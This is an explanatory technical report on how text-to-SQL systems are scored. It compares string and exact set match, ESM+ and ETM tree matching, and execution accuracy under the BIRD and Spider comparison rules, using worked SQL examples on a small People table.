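# Exact match, execution accuracy and test-suite accuracy as measures of text-to-SQL

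## What a text-to-SQL score has to decide

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the language used to query most databases. A text-to-SQL system receives the question and a description of the database and writes a query, then the database runs the query and returns the answer. The main users are people who need figures from an organisation's records but cannot write SQL. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are large sets of questions for which human annotators have already written queries. The annotators' query is the *gold query*, and the system's query is the *predicted query*. A system's score is the share of questions for which its predicted query counts as correct.

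A text-to-SQL score has to decide whether a predicted query counts as right, which is difficult because SQL allows many ways of writing the same request. A predicted query can look unlike the gold query and still be correct. Benchmarks have thousands of questions, too many for experts to check by hand whenever someone submits a new system, so a program has to decide. Exact match compares the two queries, execution accuracy compares the rows they return on one database, and test-suite accuracy compares the rows they return on many databases built to distinguish wrong queries from correct ones. The three measures can give different results for the same query.

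The disagreements matter more as systems improve. On BIRD, a widely used benchmark, Li, Hui and colleagues (2023) measured an execution accuracy of 54.89% for GPT-4 and 92.96% for people in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* In their survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) put the strongest published result at 81.67%, about 11 points below people. A scoring rule that misjudges one query in twenty would distort a gap of that size quite badly.

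### Tables, keys and queries

A database keeps its data in tables. A table is a named collection of rows, and every row has the same named columns, each with a type such as whole number or text. Here is a table called People:

| id | name | age |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 40 |
| 2 | Ben | 51 |
| 3 | Cy | 20 |

The *schema* of a database specifies the names of its tables, their columns and types, and the keys that link the tables. It does not include the rows, so the same schema can hold different data. In this report, "a database" means a schema filled with particular rows. A cell may be empty, which SQL marks as NULL.

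A *primary key* is a column that identifies each row, so every row must have a value in it and no two rows may share one. In People that column is id rather than name, since two people can have the same name. A *foreign key* is a column whose values must occur in another table. The manual for PostgreSQL, a common database system, gives the example of an orders table whose product numbers must all appear in a products table, which prevents orders for products that do not exist.

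A simple query gives the columns to return after SELECT, the table after FROM and a condition after WHERE:

```sql
SELECT name FROM People WHERE age >= 34
```

The database returns the name column of the rows in People for which the condition is true, here Ana and Ben. The table a query returns is its *result*. Spider's databases run on SQLite. According to SQLite's manual page *SELECT*, WHERE drops a row when the condition is false or NULL, so a person with no recorded age never appears in this result.

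Three more keywords work on the remaining rows. DISTINCT removes duplicates, ORDER BY sorts the rows, and LIMIT keeps only the first N. Adding `ORDER BY age DESC LIMIT 1` to the query above would return only the oldest person's name. If two people tie for oldest, SQLite leaves their order undefined, so either name may come back. Without ORDER BY, the order of the whole result is undefined.

JOIN and GROUP BY take a little longer to explain. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Spider*, the paper behind the benchmark of that name, include the question "For each stadium, how many concerts are there?" A query much like their gold query answers it:

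```sql
SELECT stadium.name, COUNT(*)
FROM stadium JOIN concert
ON concert.stadium_id = stadium.stadium_id
GROUP BY stadium.stadium_id
```

The word before each dot is the name of the column's table. JOIN pairs each concert with the stadium that has the same stadium_id, GROUP BY gathers the pairs into one group per stadium, and COUNT(\*) counts the pairs in each group. A stadium that has never held a concert has no pairs, so it is missing from the result, though a reader of the question might have expected a row with a zero.

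### The Spider and BIRD benchmarks

Spider has 10,181 questions and 5,693 different gold queries, over 200 databases from 138 subject areas. Eleven computer science students spent about 1,000 hours writing and reviewing them. Yu and colleagues used separate databases for training and testing, so systems are tested only on schemas they did not see in training. The databases average about 2,000 rows each. BIRD, which appeared five years later, has 12,751 pairs of question and gold query over 95 databases from 37 professional fields. Its databases average about 549,000 rows each and take up 33.4 gigabytes in total. Most of them come from public collections of real data and keep its messy values, such as salaries stored as text with a currency sign in front. Many BIRD questions also need knowledge from outside the tables, which Li and colleagues supply as written hints. For the basketball database,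 one hint is that a "center" is a player whose position column holds the letter C.

### One question and five predictions

*Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020), which introduced test-suite accuracy, illustrates the scoring problem with a query about people aged 34 or over. A smaller version of that example fits the People table above. The question is "What are the names of the people aged 34 or over?", and the gold query is again `SELECT name FROM People WHERE age >= 34`. Suppose five systems answer as follows.

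| | Predicted query | Change from the gold query |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | `SELECT name FROM People WHERE NOT age < 34` | states the condition the other way round |
| P2 | `SELECT name FROM People WHERE age > 34` | leaves out people aged exactly 34 |
| P3 | `SELECT name FROM People WHERE age >= 30` | lets in people aged 30 to 33 |
| P4 | `SELECT name, age FROM People WHERE age >= 34` | returns the age as well |
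| P5 | `SELECT DISTINCT name FROM People WHERE age >= 34` | lists a repeated name once |

Most people who know SQL would accept P1 and reject P2 and P3. P4 and P5 are harder to judge, because P4 returns everything the question asks for plus something extra, and P5 gives a different result from the gold query only when two people aged 34 or over share a name.

### Semantic equivalence

The natural standard for P1 is that it returns what the gold query returns whatever rows the table happens to hold. Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of all databases that fit the schema, and $g(D)$ and $p(D)$ for the results of the gold query and the predicted query on a database $D$. The two queries are *semantically equivalent* if

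$$\forall D \in \mathcal{D}: \quad g(D) = p(D).$$

P1 meets this standard. An age that is not below 34 is 34 or more, so both conditions select the same people. If the age is missing, both conditions are NULL and WHERE drops the row. P2 fails because the two results differ on a database with one person aged exactly 34. Such a database *distinguishes* the two queries. P3 also fails, because a database with one person aged 31 gives different results.

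The keys in the schema limit which databases belong to $\mathcal{D}$. If name were the primary key of People, no name could repeat, and P5 would be equivalent to the gold query. Since it is not, whether P5 is equivalent depends on what the equals sign means. Chu, Weitz and colleagues (2016) point out in *HoTTSQL*, a paper on proving queries equivalent, that SQL switches freely between treating a result as a bag, in which duplicate rows count, and as a set, in which they do not. P5 is equivalent to the gold query under set comparison but not under bag comparison. A score also has to specify whether row order and column order matter.

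The definition also assumes that each query has one fixed result on each database. Queries with LIMIT can break that assumption because the order of tied rows is undefined.

Equivalence can be hard to see even in short queries. Chu and colleagues discuss a pair which, with People in place of their abstract table, looks like this:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT name FROM People

SELECT DISTINCT x.name FROM People AS x, People AS y
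WHERE x.name = y.name
```

The second query joins People to itself, as x and y. Every row matches at least itself, so no name is lost, and DISTINCT removes the duplicates that extra matches add. The two queries are equivalent if every cell holds a value, which is how Chu and colleagues model a table. They are not equivalent if the name column can contain NULL, because SQL does not treat NULL = NULL as true. The second query then leaves out the NULL row that the first returns.

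Chu and colleagues note that the equivalence of arbitrary SQL queries is undecidable, meaning that no method can take any two queries and always determine correctly whether they are equivalent. Such a method would also solve the unsolvable halting problem, which is to determine whether any given computer program will ever finish. For any program, one can write a query, over a suitable schema, that returns a row exactly when the tables contain a complete record of the program running from its first step to its last. That query is equivalent to one that never returns anything if and only if the program never finishes.

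This limit applies to general methods, and many particular pairs are easy, including P1 and P2. Complete methods also exist for some classes of query. Chu and colleagues built one for conjunctive queries, which, roughly, combine tables and select rows by requiring that several equalities all hold. Benchmark queries often do more than this, and Zhong and colleagues object that the formal tools available at the time could not express sorting or comparisons of decimal numbers.

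The impossibility is also lopsided. If two queries differ, a program that tries ever larger databases will in the end reach one that distinguishes them, and that single database is proof. If the queries are equivalent, the search goes on for ever, and no amount of agreement along the way amounts to a proof. Every practical score is therefore an approximation to semantic equivalence. Zhong and colleagues arrange the main ones in a chain, in which passing one test implies passing the next:

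exact match ⇒ semantic equivalence ⇒ same result on every database of a test suite ⇒ same result on one database

The first arrow holds because identical queries return identical results. The second holds because queries that agree on all databases agree on any selection of them. The third holds only if the single database is in the test suite. None of the arrows can be reversed. P1 is equivalent to the gold query but doesn't match it, and two queries that agree on a hundred databases may differ on the next.

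Over a whole benchmark, the chain implies that exact match can only understate the share of predicted queries that are equivalent to the gold query, while execution accuracy and test-suite accuracy, which compare results, can only overstate it. Test-suite accuracy is at least as close to the true share as execution accuracy.

The scores in use depart from this ideal. Spider's version of exact match, for example, does not compare the values inside conditions, as Yu and colleagues state, so even a match does not guarantee equivalence.

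### Wrong by the gold query, wrong by the question

Someone who asks a database a question wants an answer, not a match to the gold query, so a predicted query can be wrong in two senses. In the strict sense, it is wrong if it is not equivalent to the gold query. In the broad sense, it is wrong if it does not give the asker what they wanted. A *false positive* is a wrong query that a score accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct query that a score rejects. The meaning of both terms depends on the sense of "wrong", so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which sense it uses.

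*SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) searches for databases on which the predicted and gold queries return different results. It traces these differences to a wrong predicted query, a wrong gold query, or a question ambiguous enough to justify both queries. The strict and broad senses agree only in the first case.

One wrong gold query in BIRD comes from a medical database. The question asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The annotator meant to exclude two codes for normal results, "-" and "+-", but wrote the condition as `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQL treats the text after OR as a separate condition that is always false, so the query excludes only the first code. A predicted query that excludes both is wrong in the strict sense, because it is not equivalent to the gold query, but right in the broad sense, because it answers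 the question. On BIRD's own database the two queries return the same date, so comparing their results doesn't reveal the annotator's mistake. All ten systems that Klopfenstein and colleagues tested wrote queries that are not equivalent to this gold query. A score that required strict equivalence would mark them all wrong, including any that interpreted the question correctly.

The ambiguous case is the question of how many male patients, tested between 1995 and 1997 and then diagnosed with Behcet disease, did not stay in hospital. The gold query counts a patient once for every matching examination, while the predicted query counts each patient only once. Klopfenstein and colleagues think the first reading is reasonable for someone studying the hospital's workload and the second for someone interested in the number of patients.

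Both benchmarks were designed so that the two senses would agree. For BIRD, two annotators independently wrote a query for each question, and experts stepped in when the results differed. The protein question shows that mistakes still got through. Yu and colleagues told Spider's annotators to avoid vague questions such as "What is the most popular class at University X?", where "popular" could refer to ratings or to enrolment. They also required each question to specify the information to return, because otherwise nobody could tell whether an extra column was acceptable.

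By that rule P4 is wrong, because the question about People asks for names and P4 adds ages. A person reading the list would probably not mind, but software that expects a single column might fail. Whether P5 is correct depends even more on the purpose. If there are two Anas over 34, someone planning dinner seats needs both in the list, but someone who only wants to know which names occur does not.

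## Exact match: comparing the text and clauses of two queries

The simplest way to score a predicted query is to compare it with the gold query without running either. In the strictest version, string match, the two texts must be identical. For $N$ questions with gold queries $g_i$ and predicted queries $p_i$, the score is

$$\text{string match} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[p_i = g_i]$$

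where $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the two texts are the same and 0 if they are not. String match needs no database and almost never accepts a wrong query. The price is a large number of false negatives. All five predictions about the People table fail, including P1, which is equivalent to the gold query. Dave and colleagues give an even milder case, in which two queries differ only in the order of their conditions and the score is still 0.

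For this reason, most versions of exact match remove some differences in how the two queries are written before comparing them. Removing more differences means accepting more correct queries, but only some differences can be removed without also accepting wrong queries.

### Logical forms and canonical strings

*Seq2SQL* (2017) introduced WikiSQL, a benchmark of 80,654 questions about 24,241 tables. The paper reports *logical-form accuracy*, the share of predicted queries that match the gold query as strings. It acknowledges that this measure penalises correct queries that are written differently, but uses it alongside execution accuracy because a wrong query can return the right result.

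WikiSQL queries return one column of one table, perhaps with a function such as COUNT, and filter the rows with simple conditions. There are few ways to rewrite such a query, and the main one is to reorder the conditions. *SQLNet* (2017) therefore added *query-match accuracy*, which converts both queries to a canonical representation, a single standard way of writing them, and checks whether they match exactly. *A Comprehensive Exploration on WikiSQL with Table-Aware Word Contextualization* (2019) also ignored the order of conditions but kept the name logical-form accuracy. As a result, the term can refer to slightly different measures in different WikiSQL papers.

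Canonical string match is still in use. *OptiSQL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to evaluate a system that writes SQL from pictures of tables. The procedure standardises keyword capitalisation, spacing and punctuation, removes redundant brackets, and alphabetically sorts each run of conditions joined only by ANDs or only by ORs. It does not change joins, subqueries or nested conditions, because rewriting those can change what a query means.

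The paper reports 76% canonical match but only 66% execution accuracy for its main system. The canonical score should not be the higher of the two, because queries that match after such cautious changes should return the same rows. Timeouts count as failed executions, but they make up only 2% of outcomes in the paper's breakdown, too few to explain the gap. The breakdown also puts correct executions at 76%, so perhaps the two columns of scores were swapped.

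### Component match

Spider's queries have joins, groups and subqueries, so they can be rearranged in far more ways than WikiSQL's. Yu and colleagues therefore compared queries in pieces. Their *component match* separately scores SELECT, WHERE, GROUP BY, ORDER BY and the query's keywords. Order within a component mostly doesn't matter, so a SELECT clause with an average, a minimum and a maximum matches one with the same three in another order.

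Scoring each component separately helps to show where a system goes wrong. The best system in the Spider paper, an adapted SQLNet, got 12.4% of whole queries right on databases it had not seen in training. It scored 64.0% on keywords and 44.5% on SELECT but 19.8% on WHERE, so conditions were its weakest point.

Component match has no single definition either. For Spider, Yu and colleagues average an F1 score, which combines the share of predicted items that are right with the share of gold items that the prediction contains. *ROSE* (2026) defines the measure as the proportion of the gold query's components that the predicted query matches. *Text-to-SQL in the Wild* (2021) generalises the measure by parsing both queries into trees and computing F1 over their sub-trees. Its parser handles a much wider range of SQL than Spider's. All three give partial credit, which helps with diagnosis, but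 a query with one wrong clause out of five still gives the user a wrong answer.

### Exact set match, step by step

Spider's main score in 2018 was *exact set match*, which requires every component to match. The details are in the evaluation script. ValueNet4SPARQL's *spider_evaluation.py* is a public copy of it, with changes to the part that runs queries. The matching part of this copy works as follows.

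1. **Parse.** A parser sorts each query into slots for SELECT, FROM, WHERE, GROUP BY, HAVING (a filter on groups), ORDER BY and LIMIT. Three more slots hold INTERSECT, UNION and EXCEPT, which combine the results of two queries. The gold query about People becomes "name" under SELECT, "People" under FROM and the condition "age, >=, 34" under WHERE. If the parser cannot read a predicted query, an empty query takes its place and fails.
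2. **Simplify.** The script deletes the constants from conditions, so the condition on age becomes "age, >=". It also replaces columns that a foreign key links with a single representative, because a query can often use either one.
3. **Compare the clauses.** The columns under SELECT must be the same in any order, and so must the conditions under WHERE. Repeats count, so strictly speaking these are bags rather than sets. ORDER BY columns must appear in the same order. If INTERSECT, UNION or EXCEPT adds a second query, that query goes through the same comparison.
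4. **Compare the tables.** Both queries must use the same tables under FROM.

The predicted query scores 1 if it passes everything and 0 otherwise.

The script compares a subquery inside WHERE as one block, so swapping two conditions in the subquery makes the match fail, even though the same swap in the main query would not.

### What the official version ignores

An exact set match does not guarantee that two queries are equivalent, because the official version ignores more than differences in order that have no effect. Zhong and colleagues list several ways in which it is too loose. Some are deliberate attempts to reduce false negatives, and one is a bug.

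Constants are the largest deliberate omission from exact match. Yu and colleagues argued in 2018 that systems were still too weak at choosing columns and structure for the values to be worth testing. They also thought that most users know which value they want but not the SQL around it, and could fill in the value themselves. The script also ignores the number after LIMIT and checks only whether both queries have a LIMIT, so a query for the two latest dates matches a query for the latest one.

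Exact match ignores **DISTINCT** by default. The script has a switch for it, but *ESM+* (Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi, 2024) found that the switch affects only DISTINCT inside functions such as COUNT. Even with the switch on, `SELECT DISTINCT name` matches `SELECT name`.

**Table variable names** are the short names that a query gives its tables, such as x and y in the self-join of People. Zhong and colleagues report that the official metric does not check them, since a joined query can often take the same column from either table. Their own version also skips this check, which prevents many false negatives. However, it therefore accepts an incorrect query that takes a teacher's name from the table of course arrangements instead of the table of teachers.

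**Join conditions** are the bug. The script checks which tables a query joins but accidentally skips how it joins them. Ascoli and colleagues illustrate this with a database of dogs, which, with full table names, gives this pair:

```sql
SELECT dogs.dog_id, breeds.breed_name
FROM dogs JOIN breeds ON dogs.breed_code = breeds.breed_code

SELECT dogs.dog_id, breeds.breed_name
FROM dogs JOIN breeds ON dogs.breed_code = breeds.breed_name
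```

Exact set match accepts the second query, even though it makes no sense to match a breed's name against the dog's breed code. This bug strongly affected rankings. When Zhong and colleagues ranked 21 systems, the order from the official script had a correlation of only 0.40 with the order from test-suite accuracy. Correcting how the script handled joins raised the correlation to 0.91.

The way the script treats AND and OR leaves another gap. It records which of the two words appear in a WHERE clause but not where they stand, so these two queries match:

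```sql
SELECT name FROM People WHERE age >= 34 AND name = 'Ana' OR id = 1

SELECT name FROM People WHERE age >= 34 OR name = 'Ana' AND id = 1
```

SQL applies AND before OR. On the three-row People table the first query returns Ana, and the second returns Ana and Ben.

Because of these gaps, a system's exact set match score can be too high as well as too low.

### Correct queries that it rejects

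Although exact set match is loose, it still rejects any query that gets the right result with different clauses. Zhong and colleagues include these three pairs among their examples of false negatives. The last column adds what must be true of the database for the two queries to be equivalent.

| Gold query | Predicted query | Equivalent if |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT template_id FROM Templates EXCEPT SELECT template_id FROM Documents` | `SELECT template_id FROM Templates WHERE template_id NOT IN (SELECT template_id FROM Documents)` | template_id is unique in Templates and never NULL in either table |
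| `SELECT transcript_date FROM Transcripts ORDER BY transcript_date DESC LIMIT 1` | `SELECT MAX(transcript_date) FROM Transcripts` | Transcripts has at least one row |
| `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Cars_data WHERE horsepower > 150` | the same count, after joining Cars_data to Car_names on the car's id | every car's id occurs exactly once in Car_names |

Both queries in the first pair exclude templates that some document uses, one with EXCEPT and the other with a NOT IN condition. Both queries in the second pair find the latest date, one by sorting and the other with MAX. On an empty table, the MAX query returns a row containing NULL, while the sorting query returns no rows.

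The join in the third pair is redundant. In the cars database, the id is a foreign key to the primary key of Car_names, so each car matches exactly one row there and the join doesn't change the count. Zhong and colleagues found redundant joins to be among the most common types of false negative. They add that the unnecessary join slows the query, which some people may want a score to reflect.

Comparing clauses can't establish whether the two queries are equivalent in these cases. As the last column shows, equivalence depends on keys and missing values, which neither query mentions.

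### Scoring the five predictions

Here are the verdicts on P1 to P5 under the script's rules. The last column shows the verdicts with the optional checks for values and DISTINCT switched on.

| | Equivalent to the gold query? | String match | Exact set match | Exact set match, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: `NOT age < 34` | yes | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| P2: `age > 34` | no | rejects | rejects | rejects |
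| P3: `age >= 30` | no | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| P4: adds the age column | no | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| P5: adds DISTINCT | only under set comparison | rejects | accepts | accepts |

P1 fails because it has NOT and "<" where the gold query has ">=", and the script has no rule that treats the two as equivalent. P2 fails because the script compares operators, though not constants. P4 fails because it selects two columns instead of one.

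P3 shows the problem with ignoring constants. The two queries become identical once the script deletes 34 and 30. A query for people aged 900 or over would also match, even though it returns nobody. Turning on the value check fixes this. Ascoli and colleagues object that papers on Spider kept reporting results with both checks off long after language models had become good at filling in values.

### Matching trees instead of clauses

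Ascoli and colleagues tried to repair exact match. Their first version, ESM+, fixes the faults in the script. It compares join conditions and join types, takes DISTINCT into account everywhere, checks the number after LIMIT and no longer merges linked keys. It also adds 20 rules for recognising equivalent queries.

Some rules hold on any database. For example, `age BETWEEN 20 AND 40` means the same as `age >= 20 AND age <= 40`, and a comparison means the same as NOT followed by its opposite. Others hold only under certain schema constraints. `COUNT(*)` and `COUNT(name)` are interchangeable if `name` can never be NULL, and DISTINCT makes no difference if the column is unique.

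With the value check on, these rules give the strict answer for all five predictions. The rule about NOT makes P1 pass. P5 fails because the schema of People doesn't require names to be unique. No rule covers P2, P3 or P4, so they still fail.

*ETM* (Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi, 2025), the journal version, replaces the comparison of clauses with *enhanced tree matching*. A parser turns each query into an abstract syntax tree, with the whole query at the root, its clauses as branches, and columns, operators and values as leaves. Preprocessing rules put both trees into a standard form. Then 26 equivalence rules, applied where the schema allows, remove further differences, and the predicted query passes if the two trees are the same. Comparing the trees without these rules produces many more false negatives.

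This design puts ETM at risk of false matches, because a match is reliable only if the condition attached to each rule is correct. ESM+ lists EXCEPT and NOT IN as equivalent if the first query's column is unique and never NULL, but the second query's column also has to be free of NULLs. If one document in the example above has no template_id, NOT IN returns no templates, while EXCEPT still returns the unused ones.

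ETM's measured error rates are still low. Ascoli and colleagues checked seven systems on Spider's evaluation set and five on BIRD's development set, with the value and DISTINCT checks on. ETM's worst rates were 0.3% for false positives and 2.7% for false negatives. Execution accuracy's worst false positive rate was 23.0%, for a system called C3 on Spider, and exact set match's worst false negative rate was 28.9%, for a system called CodeS on BIRD.

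These false positive and false negative rates appear to be percentages of all questions, because the results for the two metrics then agree. CodeS has an execution accuracy of 51.6% on BIRD, and subtracting 14.8 points of false positives leaves 36.8%. Its exact set match score is 9.1%, and adding 28.9 points of false negatives and subtracting 1.2 points of false positives also gives 36.8%. So CodeS wrote an equivalent query for about 37% of the questions, and exact set match rejected nearly four out of five of those queries. Its ETM score is close to that, at 36.2%.

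Much of that failure occurs because Spider's script cannot parse many of BIRD's more complex queries and marks them wrong without comparing them. The false negative rate on Spider itself, which ranges from 3.2% to 17.5%, is a fairer measure of exact set match.

The low error rates for ETM are limited evidence because the people who wrote its rules also judged the errors, and they judged strictly, by equivalence to the gold query under the schema. Many of the "false positives" they count against execution accuracy are queries that depend on an assumption the schema doesn't enforce, such as that no two rows share a name. That assumption may well be true of the data, in which case a user with that database would get the right answer.

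### Why style counts for so much

Exact match rewards a system for writing SQL the way the annotators did. Yu and colleagues told Spider's annotators to choose the same query pattern whenever several equivalent ones were possible, so that training examples would be consistent. A system that is fine-tuned on Spider, or given extra training on Spider's own questions and gold queries, learns these patterns along with the task. A general language model that only receives instructions tends to write queries in different patterns.

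Three systems from 2023 and 2024 show the effect. Ascoli and colleagues scored them on Spider's development set, in per cent:

| System | Use of Spider's training questions | Execution accuracy | Exact set match | ETM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | no direct use | 79.8 | 46.9 | 59.8 |
| DAIL-SQL | puts similar ones in the prompt as examples | 82.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| CodeS | fine-tuned on them | 83.5 | 79.4 | 76.6 |

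C3 is less than 4 points behind CodeS on execution accuracy but 32.5 points behind on exact set match. C3 runs on OpenAI's GPT models, which often write `COUNT` with a column name where Spider's annotators write `COUNT(*)`. The rule that treats the two forms as equal was the most useful one for C3.

Style explains only part of the gap. C3 is still 16.8 points behind under ETM, which doesn't penalize these habits. It more often writes queries that return the right rows on Spider's data but would fail on other data. Exact set match therefore ranks the two systems correctly but roughly doubles the gap between them. CodeS loses points under ETM, partly because the old script didn't check some of the things CodeS gets wrong, such as join conditions.

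Exact set match wrongly rejected far fewer queries when Spider was new. The average was 2.6% across the 21 systems that Zhong and colleagues examined in 2020, compared with 17.5% for C3 on the evaluation set.

In November 2020, before general language models arrived, Spider's maintainers, Yu and colleagues, announced test-suite accuracy as the official metric for Spider and two related benchmarks, SParC and CoSQL. However, Ascoli and colleagues found that the leaderboard for CoSQL, whose questions are part of a conversation, still ranked systems by exact set match and listed no system built on a general model without fine-tuning. Dave and colleagues still list exact match among the field's standard metrics in late 2026, though they call it rigid and advise against relying on any one score.

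## Execution accuracy: comparing the rows two queries return

Execution accuracy avoids the problem of style by ignoring how a query looks. The scoring program runs the gold query and the predicted query on the benchmark's database and compares their results. For $N$ questions, with $D_i$ as the database for question $i$, the score is

$$\text{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[p_i(D_i) = g_i(D_i)]$$

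A predicted query that fails to run scores 0. P1, which exact set match rejects, passes. But a wrong query also passes if it happens to return the right rows on that one database.

The equals sign in the formula can mean several things. *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation* (Moore, Verma and Dutt, 2026) defines execution accuracy with the same plain sign. But two results may differ only in duplicate rows, the order of rows or columns, or the decimals of their numbers. Whoever writes the scoring script has to choose which of these differences matter, and the teams behind the main benchmarks made different choices.

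### Set comparison and bag comparison

The choice about duplicates is the easiest to state precisely. Klopfenstein and colleagues write BIRD's rule as a set comparison, in which every row $r$ must occur in both results or in neither:

$$\forall r: \quad r \in p(D) \leftrightarrow r \in g(D)$$

Bag comparison also counts the copies. If $m_p(r)$ and $m_g(r)$ are the numbers of times that row $r$ occurs in the two results, it requires

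$$\forall r: \quad m_p(r) = m_g(r)$$

No name appears twice in the People table, so the two rules give the same verdicts. The verdicts differ if we add a fourth row for a second Ana, also aged 40.

| | Result on People | BIRD's rule | Result with a second Ana | Set comparison | Bag comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold query | Ana, Ben | | Ana, Ben, Ana | | |
| P1: `NOT age < 34` | Ana, Ben | accepts | Ana, Ben, Ana | accepts | accepts |
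| P2: `age > 34` | Ana, Ben | accepts | Ana, Ben, Ana | accepts | accepts |
| P3: `age >= 30` | Ana, Ben | accepts | Ana, Ben, Ana | accepts | accepts |
| P4: adds the age column | (Ana, 40), (Ben, 51) | rejects | (Ana, 40), (Ben, 51), (Ana, 40) | rejects | rejects |
| P5: adds DISTINCT | Ana, Ben | accepts | Ana, Ben | accepts | rejects |

P2 and P3 pass under every comparison because nobody in the table is aged between 30 and 34. P5 passes under set comparison because both results contain Ana and Ben. It fails under bag comparison because the gold query returns Ana twice and P5 returns her once.

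Set comparison also accepts queries that return too many copies of a row. Suppose a question asks which stadiums have held a concert, and the gold query lists each one once. A predicted query that joins stadiums to concerts but omits DISTINCT lists a stadium once for every concert. The repeats probably wouldn't matter to a person reading the list, but a program that counts its rows would get the wrong number of stadiums. Duplicates inside a COUNT or a SUM change the number the query returns, so the query fails under either rule.

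### BIRD's rule

Xie, Wu and Zhou (*MAG-SQL*, 2024) published a copy of BIRD's scoring scripts with their text-to-SQL system. The script for execution accuracy runs both queries in SQLite, reads each result into Python as a list of rows, turns both lists into sets and checks whether the sets are equal.

BIRD's rule compares results as sets, so row order never counts. If the question asks for everyone from oldest to youngest, `ORDER BY age DESC` returns Ben, Ana, Cy and `ORDER BY age ASC` returns Cy, Ana, Ben, but the rule treats the two queries as equivalent. Sorting matters only when a `LIMIT` follows it, because it then determines which rows the query returns.

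Column order does count, because Python treats (Ana, 40) and (40, Ana) as different rows. A programmer wrote in a comment in the copy that the script should also try other column orders, but it does not.

Python also determines when two values are equal. The numbers 2 and 2.0 match, but the number 2 and the text "2" do not. The comparison does not allow for rounding, so 0.33 does not match 0.3333. Two missing values match, unlike in SQL.

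The two queries share a 30-second time limit, so a slow gold query leaves less time for the predicted one. The prediction scores 0 if either query causes an error or the time runs out, even when the gold query is at fault.

Ties need separate treatment. If two people tie for oldest, a query with `LIMIT 1` returns one of them, while a query for everyone of the maximum age returns both. In July 2023, BIRD's maintainers announced on its project page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, that they regard both kinds of query as valid. Set comparison alone cannot accept both, because a set of one row never equals a set of two.

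### Spider's rule

Scripts for Spider commonly compute execution accuracy with the program that Zhong and colleagues wrote for test-suite accuracy. The program runs both queries on every database in a folder. It measures execution accuracy if the folder holds one database and test-suite accuracy if it holds many. The Spider script that Xie and colleagues distribute also uses this comparison.

The programmer vejvarm (2024) posted a copy adapted to run other query languages as well. For SQL it works as follows.

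1. **Remove DISTINCT.** The script deletes DISTINCT from both queries unless the user asks to keep it.
2. **Run the queries.** Each query has 60 seconds. A predicted query that fails or runs out of time is wrong. If the gold query fails, the whole script stops with an error, so somebody has to fix the benchmark.
3. **Compare sizes.** The results must have the same number of rows and of columns. Two empty results match immediately, whatever their columns.
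4. **Look for a column order.** The script rearranges the predicted columns to see whether any order makes the results equal. It tries every order for up to three columns. Ten columns have more than 3.6 million orders, so for wider results the script first samples 20 rows and rules out pairs of columns whose values do not fit.
5. **Compare rows.** The script compares the rows as bags, or as ordered lists if the gold query contains the words ORDER BY.

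Removing DISTINCT partly undoes the effect of comparing results as bags. With two Anas in the table, P5 should fail, but it passes because the script deletes its DISTINCT, which makes it the same as the gold query. P5 fails only if the user keeps DISTINCT.

This step can also make a correct query fail. If the gold query were `SELECT DISTINCT name FROM People`, a system could write `SELECT name FROM People GROUP BY name` and get the same names. The script would remove DISTINCT from the gold query but leave GROUP BY in the prediction. If two people were named Ana, the results would not match, because the gold query would return "Ana" twice and the prediction would return it once.

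The test for ORDER BY is also crude. It checks whether the words appear anywhere in the gold query, including inside a subquery, where sorting may not affect the order of the final rows. But unlike BIRD's rule, which never enforces order, it does so for most questions that ask for a sorted list.

Another switch helps systems that do not predict constants. When it is on, the script inserts the gold query's constants into the predicted query in every possible way and accepts the prediction if any version passes. P3 would then pass on any database, because one version replaces 30 with 34. The switch would not help P2, whose mistake is in the operator.

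### The rules side by side

In Spider 2.0, a newer benchmark built on company databases, annotators select the columns that an answer needs, and the evaluation script checks whether the predicted result contains them. The script ignores other columns and allows small differences in numbers.

| | Duplicate rows | Row order | Column order | Extra columns | Rounding | Time-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
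| BIRD | ignored | ignored | counts | rejected | no tolerance | 30 seconds for both queries together |
| Spider, with the test-suite script | count, but DISTINCT is removed first | counts if the gold query has ORDER BY | ignored | rejected | no tolerance | 60 seconds for each query |
| Spider 2.0 | count | set for each question | ignored | allowed | small tolerance | – |

BIRD's criterion is stricter than Spider's about column order but more lenient about duplicates and row order, so a query can pass either benchmark's test and fail the other's. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIUS-SQL*, call BIRD's criterion stricter because column order counts, but that reason applies only to columns.

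Papers that introduce their own test data add further rules. *LLM-Driven Data Generation and a Novel Soft Metric for Evaluating Text-to-SQL* (Sutanto, Kenrick and colleagues, 2025) tests systems on a database about aircraft maintenance. Its execution accuracy ignores column order but requires the same row order, even if the question does not ask for sorting. SQL does not define row order without ORDER BY, so two equivalent queries can fail this check.

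An execution accuracy score can be interpreted only if its comparison rule is known. Luo and colleagues report 75.88% on BIRD's development set and 91.20% on Spider's test set for the same system. BIRD's questions are harder, which probably explains most of the gap, but the two scores also use different definitions of a correct result.

### Allowing extra columns

BIRD, Spider and exact set match all reject P4, although its result contains every name the question asks for. Martín-Abellán and Kröll (2026), in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data*, compute three versions of execution accuracy to separate this kind of disagreement from others. Each version allows numbers to differ by 0.01.

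- **Strict** requires the same columns in the same order.
- **Partial** allows the columns in any order.
- **Relaxed** also allows extra columns, provided the number of rows is the same.

If the gold query returns name and age, a query that returns age and name fails the strict version and passes the other two. P4 passes only the relaxed version. The gap between the strict and partial scores is the share of predictions that differ only in column order, and the gap between the partial and relaxed scores is the share that differ only by additional columns.

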